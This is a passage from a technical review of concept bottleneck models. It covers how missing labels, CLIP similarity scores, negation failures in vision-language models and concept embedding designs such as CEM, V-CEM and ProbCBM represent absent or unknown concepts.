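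If $q$ is the same for all images, every output shrinks by the same factor. The ranking of images stays the same, so an AUC test can't detect the problem, but dividing the outputs by $q$ corrects it. Division does not work when $q$ depends on the image, as in Shi and colleagues' labels, where $q$ is 1 for the concepts on the class's list and 0 for the rest. If the detector checks for plants only in pictures of patios, a living room full of plants gets a 0, and the encoder can fit the labels best by learning to recognise plants on patios. The activation for "plant" then contains information about the class, which is a form of concept leakage.

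The standard remedy is to leave out the entries that nobody checked. Let $p_j$ be the encoder's probability for concept $j$ and $c_j$ its label, and let $m_j$ be 1 if somebody checked the concept and 0 otherwise. The masked binary cross-entropy for one image is

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \big[c_j \ln p_j + (1-c_j)\ln(1-p_j)\big].$$

Irvin and colleagues used the same formula to leave out uncertain labels. Its derivative with respect to the logit of concept $j$ is $m_j(p_j - c_j)$. Suppose an encoder correctly gives 0.9 to a plant that nobody checked for. If the missing label is filled in as zero, the derivative is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, so training pushes the activation down strongly. With the mask, the derivative is 0, so the entry has no effect.

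Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the same 4,751 concepts and training settings. Accuracy was almost equal, at 81.91% with filled-in zeros and 81.44% with masking. When they removed the unqueried concepts before classifying the test images, the zero-filled model's accuracy rose to 86.46%, while the masked model's fell to 80.86% and 30.63% of its predictions changed. The masked model was evidently using these concepts, and they slightly improved its accuracy overall.

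The 86.46% accuracy cannot be obtained in practice, because choosing which concepts to remove requires the concept list for the image's true class, which a deployed model does not have. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the test as diagnostic. Masking stops training from pushing down the activations of unqueried concepts, but it adds no evidence about whether those concepts are present.

### Labels that are missing because of their value

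Masking works if labels are missing at random, which in statistics means that whether a label is missing does not depend on its value once the observed data, here the image, are taken into account. Among images that look alike, those with a label then show the concept as often as those without one, and an encoder can learn the right probability from the labelled ones alone. (If the gaps don't depend on the image either, the labels are missing *completely* at random, as in the example with a constant $q$.)

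Labels can also be missing because of their value. Radiologists are more likely to mention a fracture they see than to note that there isn't one. Let $r_1$ be the probability that a label exists when the concept is present and $r_0$ the probability that it exists when the concept is absent, for images that look alike. Among the labelled images, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds}(c=1 \mid x, \text{labelled}) = \frac{r_1}{r_0} \times \text{odds}(c=1 \mid x).$$

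A masked encoder learns the odds on the left. Suppose radiologists mention 90% of fractures but note that there is no fracture in only 30% of the other cases. For an X-ray with a true probability of 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3, the ratio of 90% to 30%, gives 3 to 4, so the masked encoder outputs 43%. Filling the blanks with zeros would give $0.9 \times 0.2$, or 18%, which is much closer to the true 20%.

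Zero-filling can therefore be the better choice when annotators almost always record a concept that is present. A missing label is then good evidence of absence, just as a reliable detector's failure to fire is. Zero-filling loses this advantage when annotators miss many instances of a concept or were never asked about it. Masking can also fail in practice. In CheXpert's results for cardiomegaly, the model that left out the uncertain cases, which were largely the borderline ones, did worst.

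Even labels that are missing at random can leave gaps that masking does not fill. If nobody checks for plants in living rooms, the encoder has to extrapolate from labelled images of patios. The extrapolation may well be good, but nobody can confirm that from the training data, so somebody has to label at least a few images of every kind.

### A label format and its cost

A dataset can avoid most of these problems by storing one of four answers for every concept and image.

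| Stored answer | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The wings are black | Target 1 |
| Absent | The wings are in view and brown | Target 0 |
| Cannot tell | The wings are out of view | No target for "black wings"; a positive example for a separate "cannot tell" output |
| Not asked | Nobody checked the wings | Masked from both |

"Cannot tell" and "not asked" need separate entries because only "cannot tell" describes the image. If training masks both, the encoder never gets an example of a hidden wing labelled as hidden, and will probably guess the wing's colour from the species.

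Three more fields are worth keeping: the annotator's certainty, which preserves weak evidence; the source of the label, which shows whether a person or a detector supplied it; and the rule for choosing questions, which lets later users judge whether missing labels depend on what the answers would have been. Species-level frequencies belong in a separate file, as in the original CUB download. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) also separates frequency from certainty when it asks a language model to identify a bird from a witness's description. It uses a number for how common a feature is in each candidate species and a word for how sure the witness is of having seen it.

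The four answers fit into two bits, so storing them takes almost no space. Recording hidden parts separately doesn't have to reduce accuracy either. Saralajew and colleagues trained label predictors on CUB's per-image annotations, with 1 for present, −1 for absent and 0 for masked entries. The best predictor identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, both with nothing masked and with the "not visible" entries masked. Accuracy was much lower when only the entries marked "definitely" were kept, so certainty is more useful as a stored field than as a filter. A builder who gives up species-level labels should still expect lower accuracy, since published CBMs often reach 70% or more on CUB.

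Most of the expense is human labour. Having one worker answer 28 questions about each of CUB's 11,788 photographs takes about 330,000 answers, and having five workers answer each question, as in CEBaB, would take 1.65 million. Auditing a random sample of the blanks costs less. Estimating the share of blanks where the concept is actually present to within five percentage points takes at most about 385 judgements per concept, or some 43,000 for CUB's 112 concepts. Builders with less money can start with the concepts that have the largest weights in the label predictor, where a false zero affects the prediction most.

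## Scoring absence with vision-language models

To avoid labelling images by hand, many recent CBMs take their concept activations from a vision-language model, which is trained on a huge collection of captioned images to match pictures with text. The model is usually CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, and the builder only has to supply the concepts' names. But a low CLIP score is very weak evidence that a concept is absent, and testing for absence directly, with a phrase such as "a room with no couch", often fails too.

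### How CLIP scores a concept

CLIP has an image encoder $E_V$ and a text encoder $E_T$. Each turns its input into a list of several hundred numbers, which CLIP rescales so that, as a vector, it has length 1. The concept activation for a photograph $x$ and a phrase $t$, such as "a photo of a couch", is the inner product

$$s(x,t) = E_V(x)\cdot E_T(t).$$

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, called their cosine similarity, and ranges from −1 to 1. Training raised each image's similarity to its own caption and lowered its similarity to other images' captions, so the score measures how well the phrase would fit the image as a caption.

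Real scores fall within a small part of the range. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) reports averages between 12.7 and 19.4 for both present and absent concepts, on a scale that evidently multiplies the cosine by 100. Typical scores also differ between datasets. Absent concepts in ImageNet photographs averaged 19.2, higher than the 15.6 for visible concepts in photographs of birds, so no single threshold could work for both. Some images also score high with every phrase.

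Standardising the scores helps a little. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean over the training data and divide by the standard deviation. Doing this separately for each concept removes the differences in offset, but a zero then means "as similar as the average training image", which depends on the concept's base rate. Suppose pictures with a couch have an average score of 0.19 and pictures without one average 0.15. If 5% of the pictures have a couch, the mean is 0.152, and a typical picture without a couch scores just below zero after standardising. If half of them do, the mean is 0.17, and zero is midway between the two groups.

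Some designs also produce exact zeros when a concept is redundant. In *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) start from about five million phrases, retrieve the 2,048 most similar to the image, and use sparse regression to rebuild the image's vector from as few of them as possible. Once "big cat" is in the sum, "large feline" adds almost nothing, so it can get a weight of zero.

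The deeper problem is that captions rarely describe what is missing from an image. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count that found negation words in only 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a large public collection of image-text pairs. CLIP is therefore trained on very few examples of negation, but has many chances to learn to associate couches with living rooms, including living rooms that have no couch.

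### Scores for parts that are out of view

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this kind of association, which they call concept hallucination. For each pair of classes, they chose a concept, such as a part of an animal or a building, that belongs to the first class but not the second. They compared CLIP's scores for the concept on three sets of images, repeating the random sampling ten times. The failure rate is how often images of the first class without the concept scored higher than those with it.

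| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept not visible | Second class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

On CUB, the comparison is no more accurate than chance. But the scores do separate the classes by almost three points, so a high score for a part mostly indicates that the photograph shows a member of a class that has that part.

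A rough calculation shows that a low score is very weak evidence that a concept is absent. The MonumAI scores have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points in both groups of the first class. If they are roughly normally distributed, the log-likelihood ratio of a score $s$ is $(18.16-18.09)(s-18.125)/2.4^2$. A score of 13.3, two standard deviations below the middle, gives −0.06, or a likelihood ratio of 0.94. If half the monuments of that style show the concept, this score lowers the probability that the concept is present from 50% to 48.5%.

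The test may overstate the problem somewhat. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that images without the concept are more often close-ups, which tend to raise the score. Some of the missing parts may also be out of view, like the Black Tern's wings. If a tail is out of view, "has a tail" is unknown and only "a visible tail" is negated. CLIP's score does not distinguish a tail that is missing or out of view from one in full view.

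Their remedy, CHILI, uses the fact that a CLIP score is largely a sum of contributions from image patches through components called attention heads. On images where the concepts' outlines were known, they measured how well each head's contributions overlapped with the outline and gave the head a weight between 0 and 1 based on that overlap. The weighted sum is meant to measure the object itself, not its surroundings.

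CHILI raised the AUC for telling visible concepts from those out of view from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB. Since 0.5 is chance, a low score remains weak evidence that a concept is out of view, even after the correction. CBMs that used the corrected scores lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but the correction requires a set of images in which somebody has outlined the concepts.

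### Roman law and random strings

Tapli and colleagues gave vision-language models concepts that have nothing to do with the images. One set contained terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law and another contained 2,500 random strings of letters. For each image they took the 100 highest activations, converted them into probabilities $p_j$ that sum to 1, and computed the entropy $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. $e^H$ can be read as the number of concepts that share the activation, from 1 if one concept has all the probability to 100 if all are equally active.

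With SAIL, a newer vision-language model, relevant concepts for ImageNet photographs had an entropy of 3.660 and Roman law terms 4.504, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 and 90 concepts. With CLIP, the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* gives 4.479 and 4.480, or about 88 concepts for both. On CUB, CLIP's scores were slightly more concentrated for Roman law terms than for the birds' own attributes. The supplement describes the separation as clear across all the models, but CLIP's figures do not support that. CLIP's distributions are flat partly because its scores span a narrow range, and small differences in score become small differences in probability. The narrow range is also a problem for a builder who reads the scores directly.

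A model can have this problem and still predict labels accurately. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a CBM with random strings as its concepts classified more than 85% of images correctly. Its concept encoder and label predictor were both linear, so together they computed $W_f W_c h$, where $h$ is the vector of image features. That product is a single linear classifier on $h$, which training can fit whatever the concepts are called, so a zero for "couch" need not have anything to do with couches. When Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the encoder, accuracy with random strings fell roughly 25 points below accuracy with relevant concepts.

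### Comparing the models with expert labels

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compared automatic concept labels with expert ones. They tested CLIP; Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts any phrase; and a small version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The table gives precision (the share of a model's labels that were correct) and then recall (the share of the correct labels that the model found), averaged over the concepts.

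| Model | Shapes3D (rendered shapes) | CelebA (faces) | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Debole and colleagues turned CLIP's scores into yes-or-no labels by fitting a separate logistic regression for each concept, using expert labels from part of the test set. This gave CLIP an advantage in the comparison, but it still did poorly on CUB.

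The high figures on CUB may partly reflect knowledge of the species, since the prompt template for LLaVA had a slot for the image's class. If the expert labels are the usual species-level ones, a detector that reported only visible features could hardly agree with them so well.

The study also contains a new source of ambiguous zeros. When LLaVA did not give a usable answer, Debole and colleagues prompted it again, and if the second answer was also unusable, they recorded 0, the same label they used for an absent concept.

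Poor concepts did not make label predictions much worse. On CelebA, a CBM trained on CLIP's scores predicted the person's recorded gender with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a CBM trained on expert concept labels.

### Asking for absence in words

A builder who can't infer absence from a low score for "couch" might instead score the phrase "a room with no couch". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach using NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model must choose the correct caption from four, which may affirm an object, negate one, or do both. On VOC2007 photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct caption was an affirmation, but only 3% when it was a negation.

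The 3% accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing because CLIP mostly ignored the word "not" and picked the caption that named something in the picture. For example, "This image does not include a dog" matches a photograph of a dog if the "not" is ignored. Larger models did no better. Two medical models had the same weakness. Their accuracy fell by 15.8% and 33.2% when they had to choose between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity" instead of between two different findings.

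Kim and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let $\alpha \ge 0$ be how strongly a photograph's vector points in the direction for "couch", and $\beta$ the same for the caption "a room with no couch". If two photographs differ only in whether there is a couch, the one without it scores higher by $-\alpha\beta$, so the caption matches the correct photograph better only if $\beta$ is negative. But training raises the caption's similarity to matching photographs, which contain no couch and have $\alpha = 0$, so $\beta$ doesn't affect those scores. Because the caption's vector has a fixed length of 1, a nonzero $\beta$ would only reduce its components in the directions that do affect them. The best value of $\beta$ is therefore 0, which gives both photographs the same score.

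This proof assumes that concepts have independent directions, and it covers only half of the training objective. CLIP's training also pushes captions away from photographs that don't match, so a photograph of a room with a couch could push $\beta$ below zero. Kim and colleagues reply that models would mostly learn a general response to the word "without", because it occurs in every such caption while any particular object is rare. Alhamoud and colleagues found this pattern in ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negated captions, which gave "no dog" and "no cat" almost the same vector. However, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that CLIP's text encoder already represents negation but makes little use of it, and that shifting the encoder's internal values in the right direction improves the results. The failure is therefore probably less absolute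 than the proof implies.

Retraining only partly improves CLIP's handling of negation. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on tens of millions of synthetic captions with negations, which raised its accuracy on four-choice questions about COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from 39% to 54%. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that one earlier method handles only captions that wrongly deny an object in the picture, that another handles only captions that correctly say an object is absent, and that each does worse than unmodified CLIP on the other task.

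The best results so far come from Kim and colleagues' own method, which needs no retraining. It removes the "couch" direction from the caption's vector, then subtracts a penalty if the photograph seems to contain a couch. For a caption with one affirmed concept, their formula for the penalty simplifies to

$$p(x) = \sigma\big(50\,[\,s(x,\text{couch}) - s(x,\text{room})\,]\big) - \tfrac14,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. With this method, the smallest CLIP model they tested went from 24% to 80% on the COCO questions and from 27% to 92% on VOC2007. (Its starting point on COCO was lower than in Alhamoud and colleagues' test, so the set-ups evidently differ.) They also built a harder test, COCO-Confusion, in which every set of candidate images includes some that contain the unwanted object. Unmodified models scored 61 to 63 out of 100 for ranking the right images first, and the repaired ones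 81 to 87.

These large gains come from a better threshold. The method marks a couch as absent when "couch" scores lower than "room", so it still treats low similarity as absence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that false positives remain. For example, a couch hidden behind a door would count as absent.

Multimodal models that answer questions in words do better than unmodified CLIP, but they also make many mistakes with negated questions. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, found that accuracy dropped substantially across 20 models when they negated the questions. On the same benchmark, where guessing gives 50%, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, measured 65% to 73% for three models with about 8 billion parameters. Adding a one-sentence strategy for the type of question raised this to 76% to 79%. A fixed rule (drop the "not", answer, then choose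 the other option) cut one smaller model's accuracy from 51% to 30%. The largest model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024, so these figures don't show how well the strongest current models handle negation.

### Four practical options

Builders can get more than a raw similarity from these models in four main ways. The table shows which states each one can return.

| Method | Weak evidence | Negated | Unknown |
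|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrating each concept's score | Slightly above the base rate | Far below the base rate | Near the base rate, like conflicting evidence |
| Paired "with" and "without" prompts | A small difference, unreliably | Only if the model handles negation | No |
| Object detector | A low-confidence box | No box | No box |
| Question with "yes", "no" and "cannot tell" | Only with an extra answer, such as "slightly" | "No" | "Cannot tell" |

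Calibration means fitting $p = \sigma(w_j s + b_j)$ for each concept $j$ on images that people have labelled as positive or negative, as Debole and colleagues did. It corrects the offset between concepts but cannot add information. If the scores of positives and negatives overlap almost completely, the fitted slope $w_j$ is close to zero and every image gets roughly the base rate, which shows that the score is uninformative. If all the negatives come from other classes, the regression will learn to recognise the class and look accurate, but it will then give tail concepts high probabilities for birds whose tails are out of view. Some negatives should therefore come from the same class as the positives.

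Paired prompting measures an image's similarity to two prompts, such as "a room with a couch" and "a room with no couch", and subtracts one score from the other. This cancels any offset that raises all of an image's scores. But unmodified CLIP gives the two phrases nearly the same vector, so the difference is mostly noise. A positively worded opposite avoids this problem where one exists, as with "a photo taken indoors" and "a photo taken outdoors". Neither version can return "unknown", because equal scores may mean either that evidence is missing or that it conflicts.

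An object detector suits concepts that have a location, such as "couch", better than concepts such as "outdoors". When it finds nothing, the object may be absent, hidden or missed, and the detection rate determines how strongly a missing detection indicates absence. A second query can separate some of these cases. If the detector finds a wing but no black wing, "black wings" is probably negated, and if it finds no wing, the concept is unknown. This requires both queries to be reliable, and Grounding DINO's results on faces suggest they aren't always.

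Of the four, only a multimodal model can return an explicit "unknown". The question should be affirmative ("Is there a couch?"), since negated wording causes many of the errors above, and the program should store an unusable reply as missing, never as 0. This method requires one question per concept and image, or about 1.3 million questions for CUB's 112 concepts.

The negation benchmarks don't measure how often such a model outputs "cannot tell" when it should. Their questions have definite answers, and Kim and colleagues filtered out cases where the unwanted object was heavily hidden, cut off or ambiguous. A builder can measure this rate on CUB by asking the model about the parts that annotators recorded as "not visible".

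## Giving presence and absence separate representations

Even when the training labels record absence reliably, an ordinary CBM represents an absent concept as a number near zero. Some designs instead give absence its own vector of numbers, called an embedding, which the label predictor receives when the concept is absent. These designs separate absence from presence, but they still represent an unknown concept as a point between the two, the same way they represent a concept with conflicting evidence.

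### How a concept embedding model works

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the best-known of these designs, usually abbreviated to CEM. A deep network first turns the photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $h$. For each concept $i$, two small layers then compute two vectors from $h$:

$$c_i^+ = a(W_i^+ h + b_i^+), \qquad c_i^- = a(W_i^- h + b_i^-).$$

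The vector $c_i^+$ represents the concept as present and $c_i^-$ represents it as absent. The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights, and $a$ is a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. For images, each vector has 16 numbers.

A scoring function then reads both vectors and returns the probability that the concept is present:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(w_s \cdot [c_i^+, c_i^-] + b_s\big).$$

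All concepts share the weights $w_s$ and $b_s$, which keeps the model small. A person sees $p_i$ as the concept activation, but the label predictor receives a mixture of the two vectors:

$$\hat c_i = p_i\, c_i^+ + (1-p_i)\, c_i^-.$$

With CUB's 112 concepts, the label predictor therefore gets 1,792 numbers instead of 112, but it is still a single linear layer. Training minimises the label error plus $\alpha$ times the error in the concept probabilities, much like joint training of a CBM.

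In the paper's example of an intervention, the model gives a concept a probability of $p = 0.1$, but an expert knows that the concept is present. Suppose the concept is "outdoors", the photograph shows a patio, and the vectors have two numbers each, $c^+ = (3, 1)$ and $c^- = (1, 2)$. The mixture is $0.1 \times (3,1) + 0.9 \times (1,2) = (1.2, 1.9)$. When the expert sets $p$ to 1, the mixture becomes $(3, 1)$. If the label predictor's weights for "patio" are $(1, -1)$, the concept's contribution to that label's score rises from −0.7 to 2. Setting $p$ to 0 would have given $(1, 2)$ and a contribution of −1.

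This correction helps only if $c^+$ is informative by itself, and the basic training scheme does little to ensure that. When $p$ is 0.1, $c^+$ makes up a tenth of the mixture and gets only a tenth of the training signal from the label. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added RandInt, which simulates interventions during training. With a probability of 0.25 for each concept, it replaces $p_i$ with the true concept label. The mixture is then either $c_i^+$ or $c_i^-$, so the correct vector gets the whole signal from the label.

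### Why absence is nothing in an ordinary CBM

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, extended CEM with a learned policy for choosing which concept to ask an expert about next. Their formula for interventions covers both CEMs and ordinary CBMs. Let $q_i$ be the expert's value for a concept the expert has corrected, and the model's own $p_i$ otherwise. The label predictor then receives

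$$\hat c_i = q_i\, c_i^+ + (1-q_i)\, c_i^-.$$

An ordinary CBM is the special case where $c_i^+$ is the number 1 and $c_i^-$ is the number 0, so $\hat c_i = q_i$. The label predictor then receives a zero for an absent concept, which adds nothing to any label's score, whatever the weights are. Absence can still change the prediction, but only by removing what the concept's presence would have added to or subtracted from the score.

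Replacing the zero with another fixed vector would not help a linear label predictor. If $w$ is the list of weights that connects the concept to one label, the concept contributes

$$w \cdot \hat c_i = w \cdot c_i^- + q_i\, w \cdot (c_i^+ - c_i^-).$$

If $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$ were the same for every photograph, the first term would be a constant that the label predictor's offset could absorb, and the second would be an ordinary weight times $q_i$. The model could then compute only what a CBM can. CEM can compute more because its vectors depend on the photograph.

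In one of the 2022 experiments, the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor given only the concepts' true values can get at most three of the four combinations right. An ordinary CBM scored 51.4%, hardly better than guessing, while CEM scored 99.2%. At least one concept's vectors must therefore have contained information that the concept's name does not suggest, such as whether the other concept was present.

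### Correct and incorrect interventions

CEM was also more accurate on photographs. On CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured 77.1% accuracy for CEM and 73.0% for a CBM with probabilities as activations. They also built a task from CelebA's photographs of faces, with 256 classes defined by eight attributes, and gave the models only six of those attributes as concepts. CEM reached 30.6% and the CBM 25.1%.

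They then replaced the predicted values of randomly chosen concepts with the true ones. CEM gained far more from these corrections than the CBMs did on the faces, but most of the CBMs gained more than CEM on CUB, where the concepts describe the species almost completely. CEM's advantage from interventions therefore depends on how much the concept list leaves out.

RandInt accounted for part of CEM's gains, since CEMs trained without it responded less to corrections. It worked less well in ordinary CBMs, where it helped slightly on the bird data but made interventions less beneficial on the face data. A CBM has no separate vectors for presence and absence to improve, so its label predictor may learn to rely less on each concept.

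When the experimenters set concepts to the wrong values instead, the CBMs' accuracy fell quickly. CEM's accuracy also fell as the errors accumulated, but a few errors reduced it only slightly. The paper suggests that a CEM's "incorrect" vectors still carry information about the task, and leaves this for future work. If so, a CEM should be less vulnerable to mistakes such as marking the Black Tern's hidden wings as not black. But if the vector for "not outdoors" still contains much of what makes the photograph look like a patio, the label may not change when a user correctly marks "outdoors" as absent.

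The 2023 paper also criticises RandInt for penalising a wrong label equally however many concepts the expert has already corrected. The intervention-aware version imposes a larger penalty after more corrections. It still assumes that the expert always knows the true value, so an expert who cannot see the wings has no way to record that uncertainty. The formula does assign 0.5, described as "full uncertainty", to concepts nobody has corrected, but this placeholder drops out of the calculation because the model's own $p_i$ replaces it.

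### What the vector for an absent concept contains

Because both vectors depend on the photograph, the absence of a concept can affect the label score differently in different photographs. In the patio example, $c^- = (1, 2)$ contributed −1 to the score for "patio". Another photograph might have $c^- = (2.5, 0.5)$, which would contribute +2. The model would report a probability of zero for "outdoors" in both cases, so a reader could not tell from the probability that absence lowered the score in one photograph and raised it in the other.

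Skirzyński and colleagues looked for such hidden content using drawings of robots. Some test robots had a type of foot that never occurred in training, so all six concepts for foot shape were absent. A simple classifier could still use the six concepts' mixed vectors to determine whether the foot was pointy, but this information had little effect on the predicted label.

Concept vectors can carry useful information beyond whether the concept is present. In a CEM trained on CUB, the vectors for "has white wings" formed separate clusters for birds with and without them, and birds of the same species lay close together within each cluster. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) searches a trained CEM's vectors for finer, unlabelled concepts and finds that people can intervene on them effectively. A cluster for "no white wings" might well contain separate groups for black and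 brown wings.

Researchers disagree about whether to accept this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, argue that it is built into CEMs and that the design favours accuracy over interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept lists are usually incomplete and that a model without leakage then loses accuracy. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", for example, the model needs some other way to recognise reptiles. On this view, leakage can be benign, provided that training also minimises the label error when all concepts have their true values. This is a reasonable defence of the model's predictions, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what a zero means, because the zero still comes with a vector that nobody can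 interpret.

The hidden content also makes corrections less effective when the input differs from the training data. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added speckled noise to test images and then corrected every concept. An ordinary CBM ended with the same accuracy as on clean images, because each correction replaced the encoder's output with a constant. CEM did significantly worse on the noisy images than on the clean ones, because the noise had altered $c^+$ and $c^-$, and an expert can only choose between these vectors, not repair them.

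### Making absence the same for every image

One remedy is to give presence and absence each a fixed reference point. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) learns two centres for each concept, $\mu^+$ for present and $\mu^-$ for absent, each the mean of a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The model still computes a vector from the photograph, but training penalises the squared distance between that vector's mean and the centre for the concept's state. A higher weight on this penalty keeps the vectors closer to the centres. V-CEM behaves like CEM when the weight is zero and approaches an ordinary CBM when it is high.

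An intervention then replaces the image's vector with $\mu^+$ or $\mu^-$. The same vector therefore stands for "not outdoors" in every corrected photograph, and noise in the image can no longer affect the label predictor through that concept. To test this, De Santis and colleagues mixed each input with random noise, ranging from no noise to pure noise, and corrected a growing share of the wrong concepts. The corrections hardly improved CEM's accuracy, but they improved V-CEM's about as much as an ordinary CBM's. Film reviews were the only case where another embedding model, ProbCBM (described below), benefited more than V-CEM. They tested only random noise, so the result may not carry over to other shifts, such as a new camera or a new hospital.

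They also used a silhouette score to measure how tightly the vectors for present and absent concepts cluster. The score compares distances within a group with distances to the other group, and is near 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart. The table gives accuracy on clean inputs, followed by this score.

| Model | Adding two handwritten digits | CelebA (faces) | CEBaB (restaurant reviews) |
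|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with a linear label predictor | 44.2% / 0.92 | 49.8% / 0.73 | 63.7% / 0.70 |
| CEM | 69.8% / 0.65 | 64.5% / 0.32 | 80.1% / 0.33 |
| ProbCBM | 27.3% / 0.59 | 51.6% / 0.31 | 77.9% / 0.41 |
| V-CEM | 73.1% / 0.85 | 64.5% / 0.41 | 79.6% / 0.59 |

V-CEM keeps CEM's accuracy and separates presence from absence more cleanly. De Santis and colleagues describe its clusters as comparable to a CBM's, which is fair for the digits, but on the faces its clustering score is much closer to CEM's. Once a user has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives only which concepts are present, as in an ordinary CBM, and loses the extra information from the input that made V-CEM more accurate.

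The 2025 paper on leakage poisoning offers a compromise called MixCEM. For each state it adds a fixed vector $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ to an image-specific part $r_i^{\pm}(x)$, which shrinks as the model becomes less certain:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

$H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the concept's probability in bits, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 when $p_i = 0.5$. Noisy images tend to give uncertain concept predictions, so the formula removes much of the image-specific part when that part is least reliable. On noisy photographs of animals, with only a tenth of the dataset's concepts available, interventions on MixCEM gave accuracies up to about 48% higher than interventions on CEM. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may stay unknown because the image is too degraded for even the expert to recognise it, in which case nobody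 can intervene on it and MixCEM may not fully block the harmful information.

### Anchors, and a measure of spread

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also use a fixed point for each state, but their model, ProbCBM, adds an explicit measure of uncertainty. The encoder represents a concept in a photograph by a normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each dimension. Two learned points serve as anchors, $z^+$ for presence and $z^-$ for absence. For a point $z$ drawn from the distribution, the probability that the concept is present is

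$$P(c=1 \mid z) = \sigma\big(a\,(\lVert z - z^-\rVert - \lVert z - z^+\rVert)\big),$$

where $a$ is a learned positive number. A point close to the absence anchor gets a low probability and a point equally far from both gets 0.5. The model averages over many such points. It computes the uncertainty separately, from the volume of the distribution, so each concept has two readable numbers, as the earlier case of the covered terrace called for.

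ProbCBM's results look promising for hidden parts. For the concept "buff legs" on CUB, a bird with visible buff legs lay near the presence anchor and one with red legs lay near the absence anchor. Two birds whose legs were out of view lay between the anchors and had visibly larger distributions. When the experimenters covered a square in the middle of each test photograph, uncertainty rose in a larger share of cases for ProbCBM than for a CBM or a CEM, whose uncertainty they measured by entropy. An intervention moves the concept to an anchor and sets its uncertainty to zero, so it suits an expert who knows whether the concept is present but gives one who doesn't know no anchor to choose.

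A large spread can mean that a part is hidden, but it can also mean that the picture conflicts with the training labels. For a photograph of a deer without spots or horns, ProbCBM gave high uncertainty for both, because it was trained on class-level labels that marked every deer as having them. Someone reading the output could easily mistake a plainly hornless deer for one whose head was out of the frame.

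### Where an unknown concept ends up

These designs still don't distinguish missing evidence from evidence that cancels out. In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, a calibrated encoder assigns 5% both to the cushions, where evidence is missing, and to the covered terrace, where it cancels out. The table uses the same vectors for all photographs, $(3, 1)$ for present and $(1, 2)$ for absent.

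| Photograph | Probability of "outdoors" | Vector sent to the label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Sunroom | 9.5% | (1.19, 1.90) |
| Cushions | 5% | (1.10, 1.95) |
| Covered terrace | 5% | (1.10, 1.95) |
| Walled room | 0.05% | (1.00, 2.00) |

The cushions and the terrace get the same vector, which is close to the walled room's, where the concept is truly negated. If half the photographs were outdoors, the vectors for the cushions and the terrace would move to the midpoint, $(2, 1.5)$, but would still be identical. The weights $p$ and $1-p$ add up to 1, so a model cannot give the positive and negative vectors both low weights when evidence is missing or both high weights when it conflicts. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) mixes a positive and a negative vector by the same formula and has the same limitation.

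In a CEM, the vectors for the cushions and the terrace would probably differ because they depend on the photograph, and a label predictor might benefit from the difference. But the training loss has no term for visibility, so the difference need not reflect whether evidence is missing, and the model outputs 5% in both cases. A builder could check whether the vectors encode visibility by training a simple classifier to predict CUB's "not visible" records from them.

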